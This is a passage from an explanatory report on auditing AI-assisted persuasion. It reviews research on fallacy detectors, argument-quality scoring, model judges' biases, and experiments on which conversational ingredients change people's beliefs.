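Models were poor at judging which questions are useful. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid without human-labelled examples for comparison, the models' agreement with people was at most 0.1, barely above chance. Favero and colleagues found a similar weakness in the model they used to select questions. In one test, 59.3% of its choices were useful, compared with 55.9% for a random pick and 93.5% for a perfect selector choosing from the same candidates. An audit that relied on models like these would still need people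 to choose the questions and look for the answers in the transcript.

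## Can automatic fallacy detection find the bad reasons?

Critical questions are slow to work through, and someone still has to judge the answers. A fallacy detector is a program meant to skip both steps by flagging the fallacies in a text. If it were reliable, an auditor could use it to count the fallacies in thousands of conversations overnight.

### What a detector does

Detection can involve three tasks: finding the span (the stretch of text that contains an argument), deciding whether the argument is fallacious, and naming the type of fallacy. Suppose the assistant had written to Dana, "Traffic next door fell by 15%, so these charges work everywhere." A full detector should pick out this sentence, judge it fallacious and label it a hasty generalisation, which draws a broad conclusion from too few cases. Many tests cover only some of these tasks. If researchers give a model the sentence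 and tell it that there is a fallacy, they test only whether it can name the type.

Some detectors are small language models trained on labelled examples. Others are general chat models with a list of fallacy types in the prompt. Researchers need labelled examples to test either kind, and what a score means depends on where those labels came from.

The best-known collection of fallacies, LOGIC (2022), has 2,449 examples of 13 types. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) reports that they come from educational websites such as Quizziz and study.com. The examples are short and clear because they were written to illustrate a fallacy. But LOGIC contains no good arguments, so it can't be used to measure how often a detector flags a good argument as a fallacy. *A Dataset of News Comments with Common Logical Fallacies* (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024) describes CoCoLoFa,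 a set of 7,706 comments on news stories. Paid workers wrote its fallacies on request, with help from a language model. Experts can also search real posts for fallacies, which is slower but closer to what an auditor would do.

The lists of fallacy types also differ. In *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) found catalogues ranging from Aristotle's 13 fallacies to more than 300. Part of the difference is the level of detail, since one list may have a single entry for appeals to emotion where another separates fear, anger, pity and pride. Similar names can also cover different things. In LOGIC, for example, hasty generalisation includes slippery slopes, which predict that one step will lead to disaster. Helwe and colleagues merged the lists that computer scientists were using into one with three levels. The top level separates fallacious from non-fallacious text, the middle has three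 groups (emotion, credibility and logic), and the bottom has more than 20 specific types.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a fallacy. Helwe and colleagues left out repetition and flag waving because they considered them rhetorical techniques. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026), which describes a competition on Italian social media posts, counts flag waving as a fallacy, along with slogans, vagueness and loaded language. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating emotion as a fallacy, because an emotion can be justified, such as fear when the house is on fire. An auditor who used the Italian list would count rhetoric together with bad reasoning, so a well-supported argument could add to the total because of one dramatic adjective.

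### The same words can be fair or fallacious

Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion, but good defeasible arguments also fit that definition. Walton treats many fallacies as ordinary argument schemes that fail a critical question, which suits conversation better. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, give the example of an argument about the climate that appeals to expertise. The appeal is reasonable if it cites a named climatologist but fallacious if it cites a talk-show host in the same way.

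Attacks on a person work similarly. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, describe the basic scheme as moving from "X is a bad person" to the conclusion that nobody should accept X's argument. Its critical questions are whether the accusation is true and whether it is relevant to the claim. If the "transport economists" in Dana's message work for the toll-camera company, she has a reason to discount their word, but much less reason to doubt a traffic count that anyone can check.

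A slippery slope argument can be reasonable too. An opponent of the charge might tell Dana that if the council charges drivers in the centre, it will soon charge them across the city. This is a fair prediction if the council has already voted to widen the zone every year, but scaremongering if it has no such plan. Helwe and colleagues discuss the sentence "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" One reader may take it as a plausible warning, while another, who knows that the virus does not spread through contaminated surfaces, sees an appeal to fear.

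In each case, the deciding fact is outside the text. A program that reads only the sentence about the council must give the same answer whether or not the council held that vote, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. A large language model may have been trained on text about the vote, or could search for it, but its verdict would then depend on how reliable that information is.

### How well do people and programs do?

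Fallacy detection software is judged against human labels, but people often disagree when labeling fallacies. In earlier projects that Helwe and colleagues reviewed, agreement on fallacies in American political debates ranged from 0.46 to 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha. On Reddit comments, where annotators looked for one type of fallacy at a time, average kappa was 0.515. Agreement was higher (kappa of 0.79) when annotators only had to spot personal attacks.

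Finding the words that contain a fallacy is harder than naming its type. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two experts searched Italian posts for 20 types of fallacy over five rounds. After each round they discussed their disagreements and corrected mistakes, but kept differences of interpretation. They mostly disagreed about which words contained a fallacy, and having to choose a type as well lowered their agreement only a little.

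The 2026 Italian competition used these posts and scored each system against both experts' labels. Its main measure was micro-F1, which pools decisions across all fallacy types, so common types count for more than in macro-F1. The best system scored 56.4 out of 100 for listing the types of fallacy in a post. When systems also had to locate each fallacy and name its exact type, the best score was 42.1. Small models trained for the task took the top three places on the easier task, ahead of a system that used OpenAI models from the GPT-5 family.

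That ranking depends heavily on which fallacies matter. The winning system scored 75 for appeals to emotion and 71 for loaded language, but 36 for hasty generalisation, 7 for appeals to authority and 0 for circular reasoning. The GPT-5 system did better on appeals to authority (51) and hasty generalisation (46), and had the best macro-F1, at 36.8. Some of the low scores are for rare types with few training examples. Even so, an auditor who used the overall winner would detect emotive wording fairly well but miss many bad inferences.

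Naming the type is easier when the whole text is a short textbook fallacy. Papadopulos and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the LOGIC test examples and a list of the 13 types. The models chose the right type for 56% to 63% of the examples. The researchers then had o4-mini, one of the six, extract typical patterns from the training examples, such as a reply that shifts from the original issue to an irrelevant one. With these patterns in the prompt, GPT-4o reached 73%. Some mistakes are hard to explain as differences of interpretation. For example, *ArgBench* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 labelled an appeal to emotion as a false dilemma, a choice that wrongly leaves out other options.

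### Recognising a pattern is not finding a mistake

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) gave an early warning about detectors in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*. They wrote 14 arguments, a valid and a fallacious one for each of seven argumentation schemes, and found that existing models struggled to tell them apart. That is too few arguments to show how large the problem is, but Singh and colleagues have since studied it on a larger scale.

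Two annotators read 183 of the texts that four popular test sets label as non-fallacious, and found only three that made proper use of an argument scheme associated with one of the fallacies. Most of the rest were bare opinions, fragments, or arguments of some other kind. A detector could do well on these test sets by treating every appeal to authority as a fallacy, because the sets contained almost no good ones.

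To test whether detectors do this, the researchers had a language model write valid arguments on the same topics as fallacious ones. Each valid argument used the same scheme as the fallacy but answered the critical question that the fallacy failed. They then compared how often detectors flagged these arguments with how often they flagged the test set's own non-fallacious texts. The table shows the results for CoCoLoFa.

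| Detector | Flagged among the test set's own non-fallacious texts | Flagged among valid arguments that share a fallacy's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained for the task | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

To check whether the detectors made errors only because the new arguments were harder or more polished, the researchers used a control set of arguments that the same model wrote on the same topics but with a different scheme. ModernBERT also flagged most of these as fallacies, but it gave them the label matching their new scheme 85.9% of the time and the original fallacy's label only 0.4% of the time. It had learned to recognise schemes and was classifying each one as a fallacy.

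Three annotators who had not seen the detector's output judged 67 of 72 sampled arguments to be valid. ModernBERT still flagged 30 of the 53 valid arguments that came from CoCoLoFa. The researchers also found 13 valid human-written arguments of this kind in the original collections. ModernBERT flagged seven of them, compared with 21 of 110 arguments that used other schemes.

The results for the chat models are less clear-cut. Qwen flagged the two groups in the table about equally often. When asked only whether each argument was fallacious, and not for the type of fallacy, Sonnet 5 flagged the new arguments 7.7 percentage points *less* often than the test set's own texts. An auditor therefore can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured with one prompt and one collection of texts will hold for another. Singh and colleagues similarly note that their 58.9% partly reflects how they produced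 the arguments.

Test designers have begun to include harder cases. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), another competition, included non-fallacious arguments chosen for their resemblance to particular fallacies. When Singh and colleagues tested ModernBERT on these arguments, it flagged 26.2% of them as fallacious. All this suggests that a detector might flag the appeal to economists and the comparison with the neighbouring city in Dana's message, even if both were good reasons.

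### Templates that show where the fault would be

An auditor can't tell what went wrong in an argument from a label such as "hasty generalisation". *Flee the Flaw* (Robbani, Reisert and colleagues, 2024) uses templates intended to make the faulty step explicit. An annotator chooses the template that fits an argument and fills its slots with words from the text. Each of the four fallacy types has five options, including one for arguments that fit none of the others.

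In the main example, a student takes a class on natural language processing at Stanford and advises others to avoid advanced courses because these courses will hurt their grades. The template has slots for the action (advanced courses), the good thing that suffers (grades) and the smaller case behind the claim (one class). It shows the unstated step from one class to advanced courses in general.

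Two expert annotators applied the templates to 400 arguments from LOGIC. One found a fitting template for 80% of the arguments and the other for 83%, and their agreement on which template to use was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha. Models did much worse, even though the researchers told them the type of fallacy. The best model, a version of Mistral 7B that the researchers had trained for the task, chose the right template 47% of the time. It got both the template and the exact wording of every slot right only 11% of the time. Under this strict scoring, "banning hairspray would prevent the end of the world" did not match "hairspray would cause the end of the world". All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

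The sentence "these charges work everywhere" fits the same template. The action is charging drivers, the benefit is lighter traffic and the smaller case is the city next door. With the slots filled, the auditor knows to ask whether one city can represent all cities. But the template would also fit if the neighbouring city were typical of hundreds of others, so someone still has to check whether it is.

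### Why most flags could be wrong

Most reasons in a conversation may be acceptable, and this makes false alarms a bigger problem than they first appear. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's reasons are fallacious, and that a detector catches 70% of the fallacies but also flags 10% of the other reasons. These are invented figures, and the detector is better at avoiding false alarms than any in the table above. Out of 1,000 reasons, the results would be:

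| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Not fallacious | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flags are right, or about 27%. In general, if *b* is the share of reasons that are fallacious, *d* the share of fallacies that the detector catches and *f* the share of other reasons that it flags:

share of flags that are right = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

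With ModernBERT's 16.6% false-alarm rate on ordinary non-fallacious texts, the share of flags that are right falls to 18%. The false-alarm rate would have to be below 4% for even half of the flags to be right.

False alarms also make differences between assistants look smaller than they are. If 10% of a second assistant's reasons were fallacious, twice the rate of the first, the same detector would flag 16% of its reasons, compared with 13% for the first. Individual conversations are even harder to judge. If the detector's errors were independent, a conversation with ten good reasons and no fallacies would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one flag.

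An auditor who knew both error rates could correct the totals. In the example, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of reasons flagged, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, gives (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true figure. But if the false-alarm rate on real conversations were 15% and the auditor still assumed 10%, the same correction would give 13% instead of 5%. To use the correction safely, a team would need people to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged reasons from the conversations under study.

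The detector in this example could still save work. People who read only the 130 flagged reasons would find 35 of the 50 fallacies, whereas reading 130 at random would find about six or seven.

### Can emotional wording hide a fallacy from people?

Auditors who rely on human readers have a different problem, because the tone of a message may affect how well people spot its flaws. Chen and colleagues tested this with 200 fallacious arguments from LOGIC, 40 for each of five fallacy types. They had language models write four emotional versions of each argument, which made 1,000 arguments including the originals. They told the models to keep the reasoning the same and to evoke one of six emotions through loaded words, vivid imagery or a personal story. In one case, a model changed people who "don't like" K-pop to people who "hate" it.

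Three people recruited online read each argument. All were native English speakers in the US or UK with some higher education. Each picked the emotion they felt most strongly, chose one of the five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

Readers judged 91% of the original arguments to be fallacious, compared with 86% of the emotional versions, a relative fall of 5.5%. Their macro-F1 for identifying the type of fallacy fell more, from 0.563 to about 0.48, a relative fall of 14.5%. Although the flaws were harder to identify in the emotional versions, those versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average.

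The arguments may have been too weak for the wording to help, as 59% of the ratings were the lowest available, "not convincing at all". Readers may have missed more fallacies because emotional language clouded their judgement, or because it made them less willing to call anything a fallacy. The experiment included no good arguments, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Some rewrites may also have altered the reasoning. In an earlier check of eight models, 89% of the rewritten arguments kept the original fallacy. The researchers chose the better models and techniques for the main experiment, which should have reduced this problem.

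Results varied with the emotion readers felt, which was often not the one the model was meant to evoke. Macro-F1 was 0.528 when readers felt enjoyment and 0.437 when they felt nothing in particular, a difference that could be chance. It was lower for sadness (0.337) and fear (0.283). Readers found arguments more convincing when they felt enjoyment, sadness or fear, and less convincing when they felt anger or disgust. These are only correlations, because the researchers could not randomly assign what people felt. A reader who already agrees with an argument may both enjoy it more and rate it as more convincing.

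Unlike Dana, the participants knew they were looking for fallacies. She might miss more of them, or she might be less affected by wording she barely notices. The results still give auditors reason to be cautious about their own coders, who read the same loaded words as users. As a precaution, auditors could have coders judge a plain restatement of each argument as well as the original.

### What a fallacy-free result leaves out

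A perfect detector could correctly find no fallacies in the assistant's message to Dana even if the assistant had invented the 15%. A false premise is an error of fact, and the inference from it may still be reasonable.

The message could also be one-sided. The assistant might give Dana four real benefits of the charge, with good evidence for each, and say nothing about low-paid commuters or about cities that had tried a charge and dropped it. Each argument would pass a fallacy check on its own, so an auditor has to know what evidence and counterarguments were available to see that the selection was unfair. Some lists of fallacies include cherry picking, but no system in the Italian competition scored above 12.5 out of 100 for detecting it in posts.

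A detector that examines only the written claims will also miss unstated premises, which may be the weakest ones. Pastor and Oostdijk cite Walton and Reed's observation that speakers prefer not to state reasons that might look weak.

Real detectors also miss fallacies. In the example with 1,000 reasons, 15 of the 870 unflagged reasons were fallacious. A reason that passes the detector therefore has a just under 2% chance of being fallacious, down from 5%, but Dana learns almost nothing from this about whether the traffic figure is true.

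## Do argument-quality scores measure soundness or persuasiveness?

A reason without fallacies can still be weak, so an auditor may also want to grade how strong the reasons are. Researchers produce argument-quality scores by asking people or language models to rate arguments or to pick the better of two. An auditor could use these scores to check whether an assistant's stronger arguments changed more minds. But that check would prove little if the raters gave high scores to whatever they found persuasive.

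### Logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) combines earlier theories into a taxonomy that many studies use. The taxonomy has 15 dimensions: overall quality, three main dimensions and 11 sub-dimensions.

| Main dimension | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|
| Cogency (logical quality) | Local acceptability: are the premises worth believing? Local relevance: do they bear on the conclusion? Local sufficiency: are they enough to draw it? |
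| Effectiveness (rhetorical quality) | Credibility: does the author seem worth trusting? Emotional appeal: does the argument make the audience receptive? Clarity: is the language correct, unambiguous and on the subject? Appropriateness: does the language suit the issue? Arrangement: do the points come in the right order? |
| Reasonableness (dialectical quality) | Global acceptability: would the audience accept the use of this argument? Global relevance: does it help people reach agreement? Global sufficiency: does it rebut enough of the counterarguments? |

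An argument can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the assistant had sent Dana this:

> You obviously care about the people who live here. The city next door brought in a charge, and now its children walk to school through quiet streets. Your city deserves that too.

The message is clear, warm and well ordered, so its rhetorical quality is high. Its logical quality is low, because quiet streets in one city are not enough to show what a charge would do in another. Its dialectical quality is also low, because the assistant ignored Dana's objection that the charge looked like a tax on commuters. A dense paragraph of traffic statistics from 30 similar cities that also covered discounts for commuters might get the opposite scores.

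Even a high logical score would not show that an argument is sound. The guidelines for expert raters count a premise as acceptable if the rater rationally thinks it is true, or sees no reason to doubt that it may be. A made-up claim that traffic fell by 15% would meet this standard. Some other dimensions are defined by the audience's response. An argument is effective if it persuades people, and globally acceptable if they accept its use. A single score for overall quality therefore mixes how well an argument supports its conclusion with how well its audience receives it.

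### Rating arguments and comparing them

Researchers collect scores in two ways. In absolute rating, a judge gives each argument a score. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts rate 320 arguments from online debates as low, medium or high on every dimension. *This House Debates AI*, which pitted a Llama model against experienced debaters, had raters score 11 dimensions on a finer scale, from 0 to 100.

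With absolute ratings, one judge's "medium" may be another's "high". In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) calculated a Krippendorff's alpha for the three experts of 0.40 overall, 0.27 for local sufficiency and 0.17 for global sufficiency. These experts were a favourable sample, since Wachsmuth and colleagues had picked them from a group of seven for their agreement in a pilot study.

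In pairwise comparison, the judge only has to say which of two arguments is better. Researchers then turn the wins and losses into scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each argument a strength, and if A's strength is *a* and B's is *b*:

chance that A beats B = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose that judges prefer A to B in 30 of 40 comparisons, and C to B in 20 of 30. If B's strength is 1, then A's must be 3, because 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, and C's must be 2, because 2 / (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67. The model then predicts that judges would prefer A to C with probability 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60, even though nobody has compared the two. Real collections contain thousands of overlapping comparisons, and software searches for the strengths that fit them best.

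Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the scores are purely relative. The strongest of 20 bad arguments still ranks first, and an auditor can't tell from its rank whether it gave anyone a good reason. The model also assumes that each argument has one fixed strength, so no set of strengths will fit if judges tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### How closely do models match human judgements?

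The study by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (which they call GPT-3) and Google's PaLM 2 to rate the 320 arguments on the same scale as the experts. Each model gave similar answers when asked the same question three times, with an overall alpha between 0.73 and 0.99. The experts' alpha was much lower, at 0.40, but it measured agreement between independent judges rather than one model's consistency across runs.

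The researchers compared the models with people only on arguments to which all three human raters had given the same score, which were probably the easier ones. PaLM 2 came closest, with an alpha of 0.71 for appropriateness and for global relevance. On local and global sufficiency, GPT-3.5 disagreed with the experts more than it would have by chance. An auditor needs those two dimensions to judge whether one city is enough evidence and whether the assistant answered Dana's objection.

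*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (May 2026) tested 12 open models on 13,952 pairwise comparisons that crowdworkers had already judged. The comparisons covered 1,271 short arguments on 20 topics from an online debate portal. For each pair, the crowdworkers and the models chose A, B or a tie for logical, rhetorical or dialectical quality. The researchers then ranked the arguments using the Bradley-Terry model. Llama 3.3 70B produced the best results, with three human-judged examples in its prompt.

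| Type of quality | Agreement with people: random guessing | Agreement with people: always the commonest answer | Agreement with people: Llama 3.3 70B | Correlation between Llama's ranking and the human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 35.6% | 48.3% | 53.0% | 0.48 |
| Rhetorical | 35.7% | 45.6% | 52.8% | 0.49 |
| Dialectical | 36.1% | 46.8% | 53.0% | 0.46 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were in the same order, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Llama's ranking is clearly related to the human one. But on single comparisons, Llama scored only five to seven percentage points higher than a program that always gave the most common answer.

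The study also reports a kappa of 0.49 for Llama, but the same calculation gives random guessing 0.29, when it should give about 0. If chance agreement is 36%, the usual formula gives Llama (0.53 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.27. It is hard to know how much better a model could do, because only one crowdworker judged each pair. If a second person would have agreed with the first only 60% of the time, 53% is close to the best possible score.

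Llama's results are almost identical for the three types of quality. The researchers suggest that all three were equally hard to judge. The crowdworkers, the model or both may instead have based all three judgments on one general impression. The basic prompt asked which argument was "logically stronger" but did not tell the model to ignore style, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might mistake confident phrasing for logic.

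The larger models' rankings were also closer to each other than to the human ranking. Qwen2.5-72B's ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with Llama's, while neither model's average correlation with the human ranking exceeded 0.48. An auditor who used a second model to check the first could therefore miss mistakes that both models make.

### Good debaters, poor judges

In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2026) tested whether an assistant that argues well is also a good judge of arguments. They used 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. The people chose subjects they had strong opinions on, from cats versus dogs to legalising cannabis.

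The models kept up coherent debates and changed some minds. Among people who debated GPT-4 Turbo while it followed formal debating rules, 11% said they had changed their position. The researchers also played audio versions to three groups of five listeners. Those who did not know AI was involved reported changing their minds 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew it was or had been warned it might be.

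Five professional annotators then assessed the transcripts. They answered questions such as whether a speaker gave reasons for the thesis, whether those reasons were relevant and made the thesis more likely, and whether the speaker dealt with counterarguments. Their average agreement was 0.86 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

When de Wynter and Yuan put these questions to GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1, the models did much worse. Their highest agreement with the annotators was 0.6, for GPT-4o on whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, and some results were 0. The models often answered that a speaker had given no supporting reasons where the annotators had found some. The models' answers were also internally inconsistent. The annotators named the player with the most points as the winner 73% of the time, compared with 37% for o3-mini and 35%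 for DeepSeek R1.

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models did not understand the debates. That is a strong claim to base on labels, and some of the disagreement may have come from how the models interpreted the scale. Even without that conclusion, the result is a problem for an audit, because whether a speaker gave any reasons is about the simplest question an auditor can ask, and people mostly agreed on the answer. A model could write Dana a persuasive message and still be unable to tell whether the message supported its conclusion, so an audit team would have to test how well a model judges arguments separately from how well it makes them.

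The judges in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Later models may well find the supporting reasons. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models, and models trained to reason at length, were harder to persuade. Being harder to persuade could help a judge resist rhetoric, but it might also make it slow to accept a good argument.

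More recent models have done poorly on a related task. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. The study paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models then played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their agreement with the real outcomes, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5.

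GPT-5.5's low score does not show that it judges arguments badly, because the forum's labels record only what changed one person's mind. That person may have been persuaded by a weak argument or ignored a strong one. A model that matched the labels perfectly would predict persuasion very well but could still be bad at judging whether arguments are sound.

### When the score already contains the persuasion

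Many quality labels have the same problem of measuring persuasiveness instead of soundness. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) used debates with recorded votes and found that models were as good as people at distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones. If audience votes decide which arguments count as strong, the "strength" score measures past persuasion. An auditor who compared that score with belief change would be checking whether arguments that persuade some people also persuade others.

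Four invented messages to Dana and other users show how misleading this can be. Suppose that tone alone moves people, whatever the quality of the reasons.

| Message | Convincingness score (0 to 10) | Score for support and rebuttal (0 to 10) | Average belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasons, warm tone | 8 | 8 | 10 points |
| Good reasons, cold tone | 4 | 8 | 4 points |
| Poor reasons, warm tone | 8 | 3 | 10 points |
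| Poor reasons, cold tone | 4 | 3 | 4 points |

The convincingness score correlates perfectly with belief change. An auditor who called it "argument quality" would report that better arguments change more minds, which is false in this example. The score for support and rebuttal does not correlate with belief change, which is the correct result.

In real data, the circularity is only partial. The raters and the users are usually different people, and raters may find an argument convincing because its reasons are good. A correlation between convincingness and belief change would still be useful for predicting which messages will work. The circularity is worst when the person whose belief is measured also rates the argument. If Dana rates the assistant's argument after changing her mind, she may call it strong because she now agrees with it.

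Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ranked the same debaters by two standards. Thirteen students and nine AI systems, built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, held 192 debates about government intervention in Britain. For the first ranking, 3,234 people compared short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. The second used formal rules of debate, under which a speaker lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. The researchers calculated both rankings with the Bradley-Terry model.

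The crowd ranked all nine AI systems above all 13 students. Under the formal rules, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The crowd's favourite, a GPT-4o system that could search a database of arguments, ranked 13th under those rules. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 38% of all pairs of debaters, compared with about 50% expected for unrelated rankings.

This is good evidence that persuasiveness and success under formal rules can diverge, but weaker evidence that the AI systems argued unsoundly. Each AI debater decided for itself whether it had conceded, so a system trained to be agreeable might lose debates it could have won. A reasonable debater should also concede to a better argument. The crowd saw only four turns at a time, while the formal result depended on the whole debate.

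The crowd's judgements also show why a reliable score may still measure the wrong thing. Individuals often disagreed about which speaker was more persuasive, with an alpha of only 0.19. But when Robinson and colleagues ranked the speakers separately for men, women, left-leaning raters and right-leaning raters, each ranking was close to the overall one. Averaging many opinions gives a stable measure of what people find persuasive, but doesn't make it a measure of soundness.

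### Scoring against stated criteria

The alternative is to ask raters whether an argument meets a stated criterion, such as having premises that are enough to support its conclusion. Researchers of group deliberation do something similar when they rate how well speakers justify their positions. A criterion gives raters something to check other than their own reaction, though rhetoric can still sway them.

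Narrow questions can also make agreement easier. In the debates that de Wynter and Yuan collected, annotators working from the same transcripts had an agreement of 0.86 on the questions about reasons and arguments, but 0.41 on who had won. For *What Pulls the Strings?* (2025), two researchers adapted the definitions of Wachsmuth and colleagues to online discussions about open-source software, and their average kappa across the sub-dimensions was 0.77.

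That is much higher than the 0.40 among the 2017 experts, although the figures are not directly comparable. The texts were different, and the two researchers had worked out the definitions together, so they may have shared some mistakes.

Another objection is that experts have opinions too. A transport researcher who supports congestion charges may be quicker than an opponent to judge the premises in favour of them sufficient. An audit team could recruit coders from both sides and report where they differ.

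Formal methods can score arguments without asking anyone for a general impression. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compares models' judgements with scores from a formal theory of argumentation. The theory calculates each argument's strength within the debate from a map of which arguments support or attack which others. But someone has to draw that map, and a false claim that nobody challenged could keep a high score.

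To measure soundness, an auditor would do best to have coders assess local relevance, local sufficiency and global sufficiency, and to have a fact-checker check the premises. Effectiveness ratings should be recorded separately. The auditor could then compare belief change with both measures to see whether users responded more to an argument's support or to its presentation.

### What sways a model judge?

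Some of the biases in a model that scores arguments come from human labels. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth, 2020) found a length bias in an existing collection of rated arguments, and a model trained on such ratings could learn to reward length.

Chen, Chen and Li measured which features of a reply were associated with success on ChangeMyView, both with the original posters and with the models. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and a higher number means the feature was associated with success. Longer replies did better with people (1.46) and with models (1.36), as did replies with links (1.16 and 1.11). Bullet points and other formatting had a small positive association in both groups, but it was statistically significant only for the models.

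Models therefore preferred length and links no more strongly than people did. Shared preferences are still a problem for an audit. If a long reply full of links gets a higher score from the model and also moves Dana further, the score will correlate with belief change whether or not the reasons are good. Length and links aren't always superficial, since a longer reply may contain more reasons and a link may lead to real evidence, though an auditor would have to open the link to check.

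In other respects, the models differed from people:

- **Credibility.** Replies that combined logic, emotion and signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, succeeded with people 57% of the time and with models 66% of the time on average. Chen, Chen and Li conclude that models give credibility too much weight.
- **Confident wording.** Words such as "certainly" went with slightly more success among people (1.07) but made no clear difference to the models (1.01). On this evidence, people are the ones who favour a confident style.
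- **New material.** People responded better to replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post (1.15), while models preferred replies that stayed close to it (0.91). A model with this preference might undervalue a reply that brought up the neighbouring city's tram line, which Dana had never mentioned.

These are correlations, and the researchers did not vary one feature at a time. The wording of the task also had a large effect. All eight models were more likely to say that a reply had failed when they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly predicted success in 38% of its judgements as the poster and 9% as an observer.

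Model judges may also favour text from other models. In the debates that de Wynter and Yuan collected, the judges chose the second player as the winner 62% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the annotators. The second player was always an AI, so the gap could reflect a preference for machine-written arguments, or the judges may have been responding to the order. Two of the 12 models in the May 2026 study, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, tended to choose argument B regardless of the arguments, and their rankings had almost no correlation with the human ranking.

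An auditor can easily deal with order effects by running every comparison in both orders and discarding the verdicts that change. A judge's preference for machine-written text matters less when every message comes from the same assistant, but it could distort a comparison between an assistant and a human persuader, or between two assistants if one of them is also the judge.

An auditor can check for the other biases by editing messages. Adding a compliment, bullet points or a link to an irrelevant page to Dana's message should not change its logical score, but removing the evidence that the two cities are alike should lower it. If the compliment raises the score and removing the evidence doesn't change it, the model is grading the presentation.

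## Which parts of an AI conversation change people's minds?

An argument's score can't show whether the argument changed anyone's mind. Several large experiments have tested this by randomly varying what the assistant did. In all of them, factual claims accounted for much of the persuasion, but some also suggest that false claims can be about as persuasive as true ones.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

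Much of this research began with conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The researchers released corrected data in September 2026, and the estimate stayed at about 20%.

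That result alone doesn't explain why the conversations worked. People may have been persuaded by the facts, the length of the replies, or a feeling that a machine doesn't take sides. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested such explanations by having 1,297 people each take part in one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4.

| What the researchers changed | Did belief still fall? |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the AI countered the belief with reasons and evidence | Yes |
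| They told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | Yes |
| They framed the exchange as a debate | Yes |
| The AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade | Yes |
| The AI kept its replies short | Yes |
| Participants rated their belief at a different point in the procedure | Yes |
| The AI's summary of the belief, which participants rated, was more or less specific | Yes |
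| The AI tried to persuade without presenting any counterevidence | No |

The changes to the rating and the summary were checks on the measurement. Explaining a belief can make people notice gaps in it, so a rating taken just afterwards might differ from one taken before. According to the magazine Nautilus, participants in the debate version also tried to convince the AI that their theory was true. The conversations still changed people's minds in that version, and when participants were warned about the AI's aim.

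If an effect survives without an ingredient, the ingredient may still have contributed to it. The experiment's arms averaged only about 160 people each, so it could easily have missed a drop of a few points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent did reduce persuasion. The two results may not conflict, since a warning could weaken the effect without removing it.

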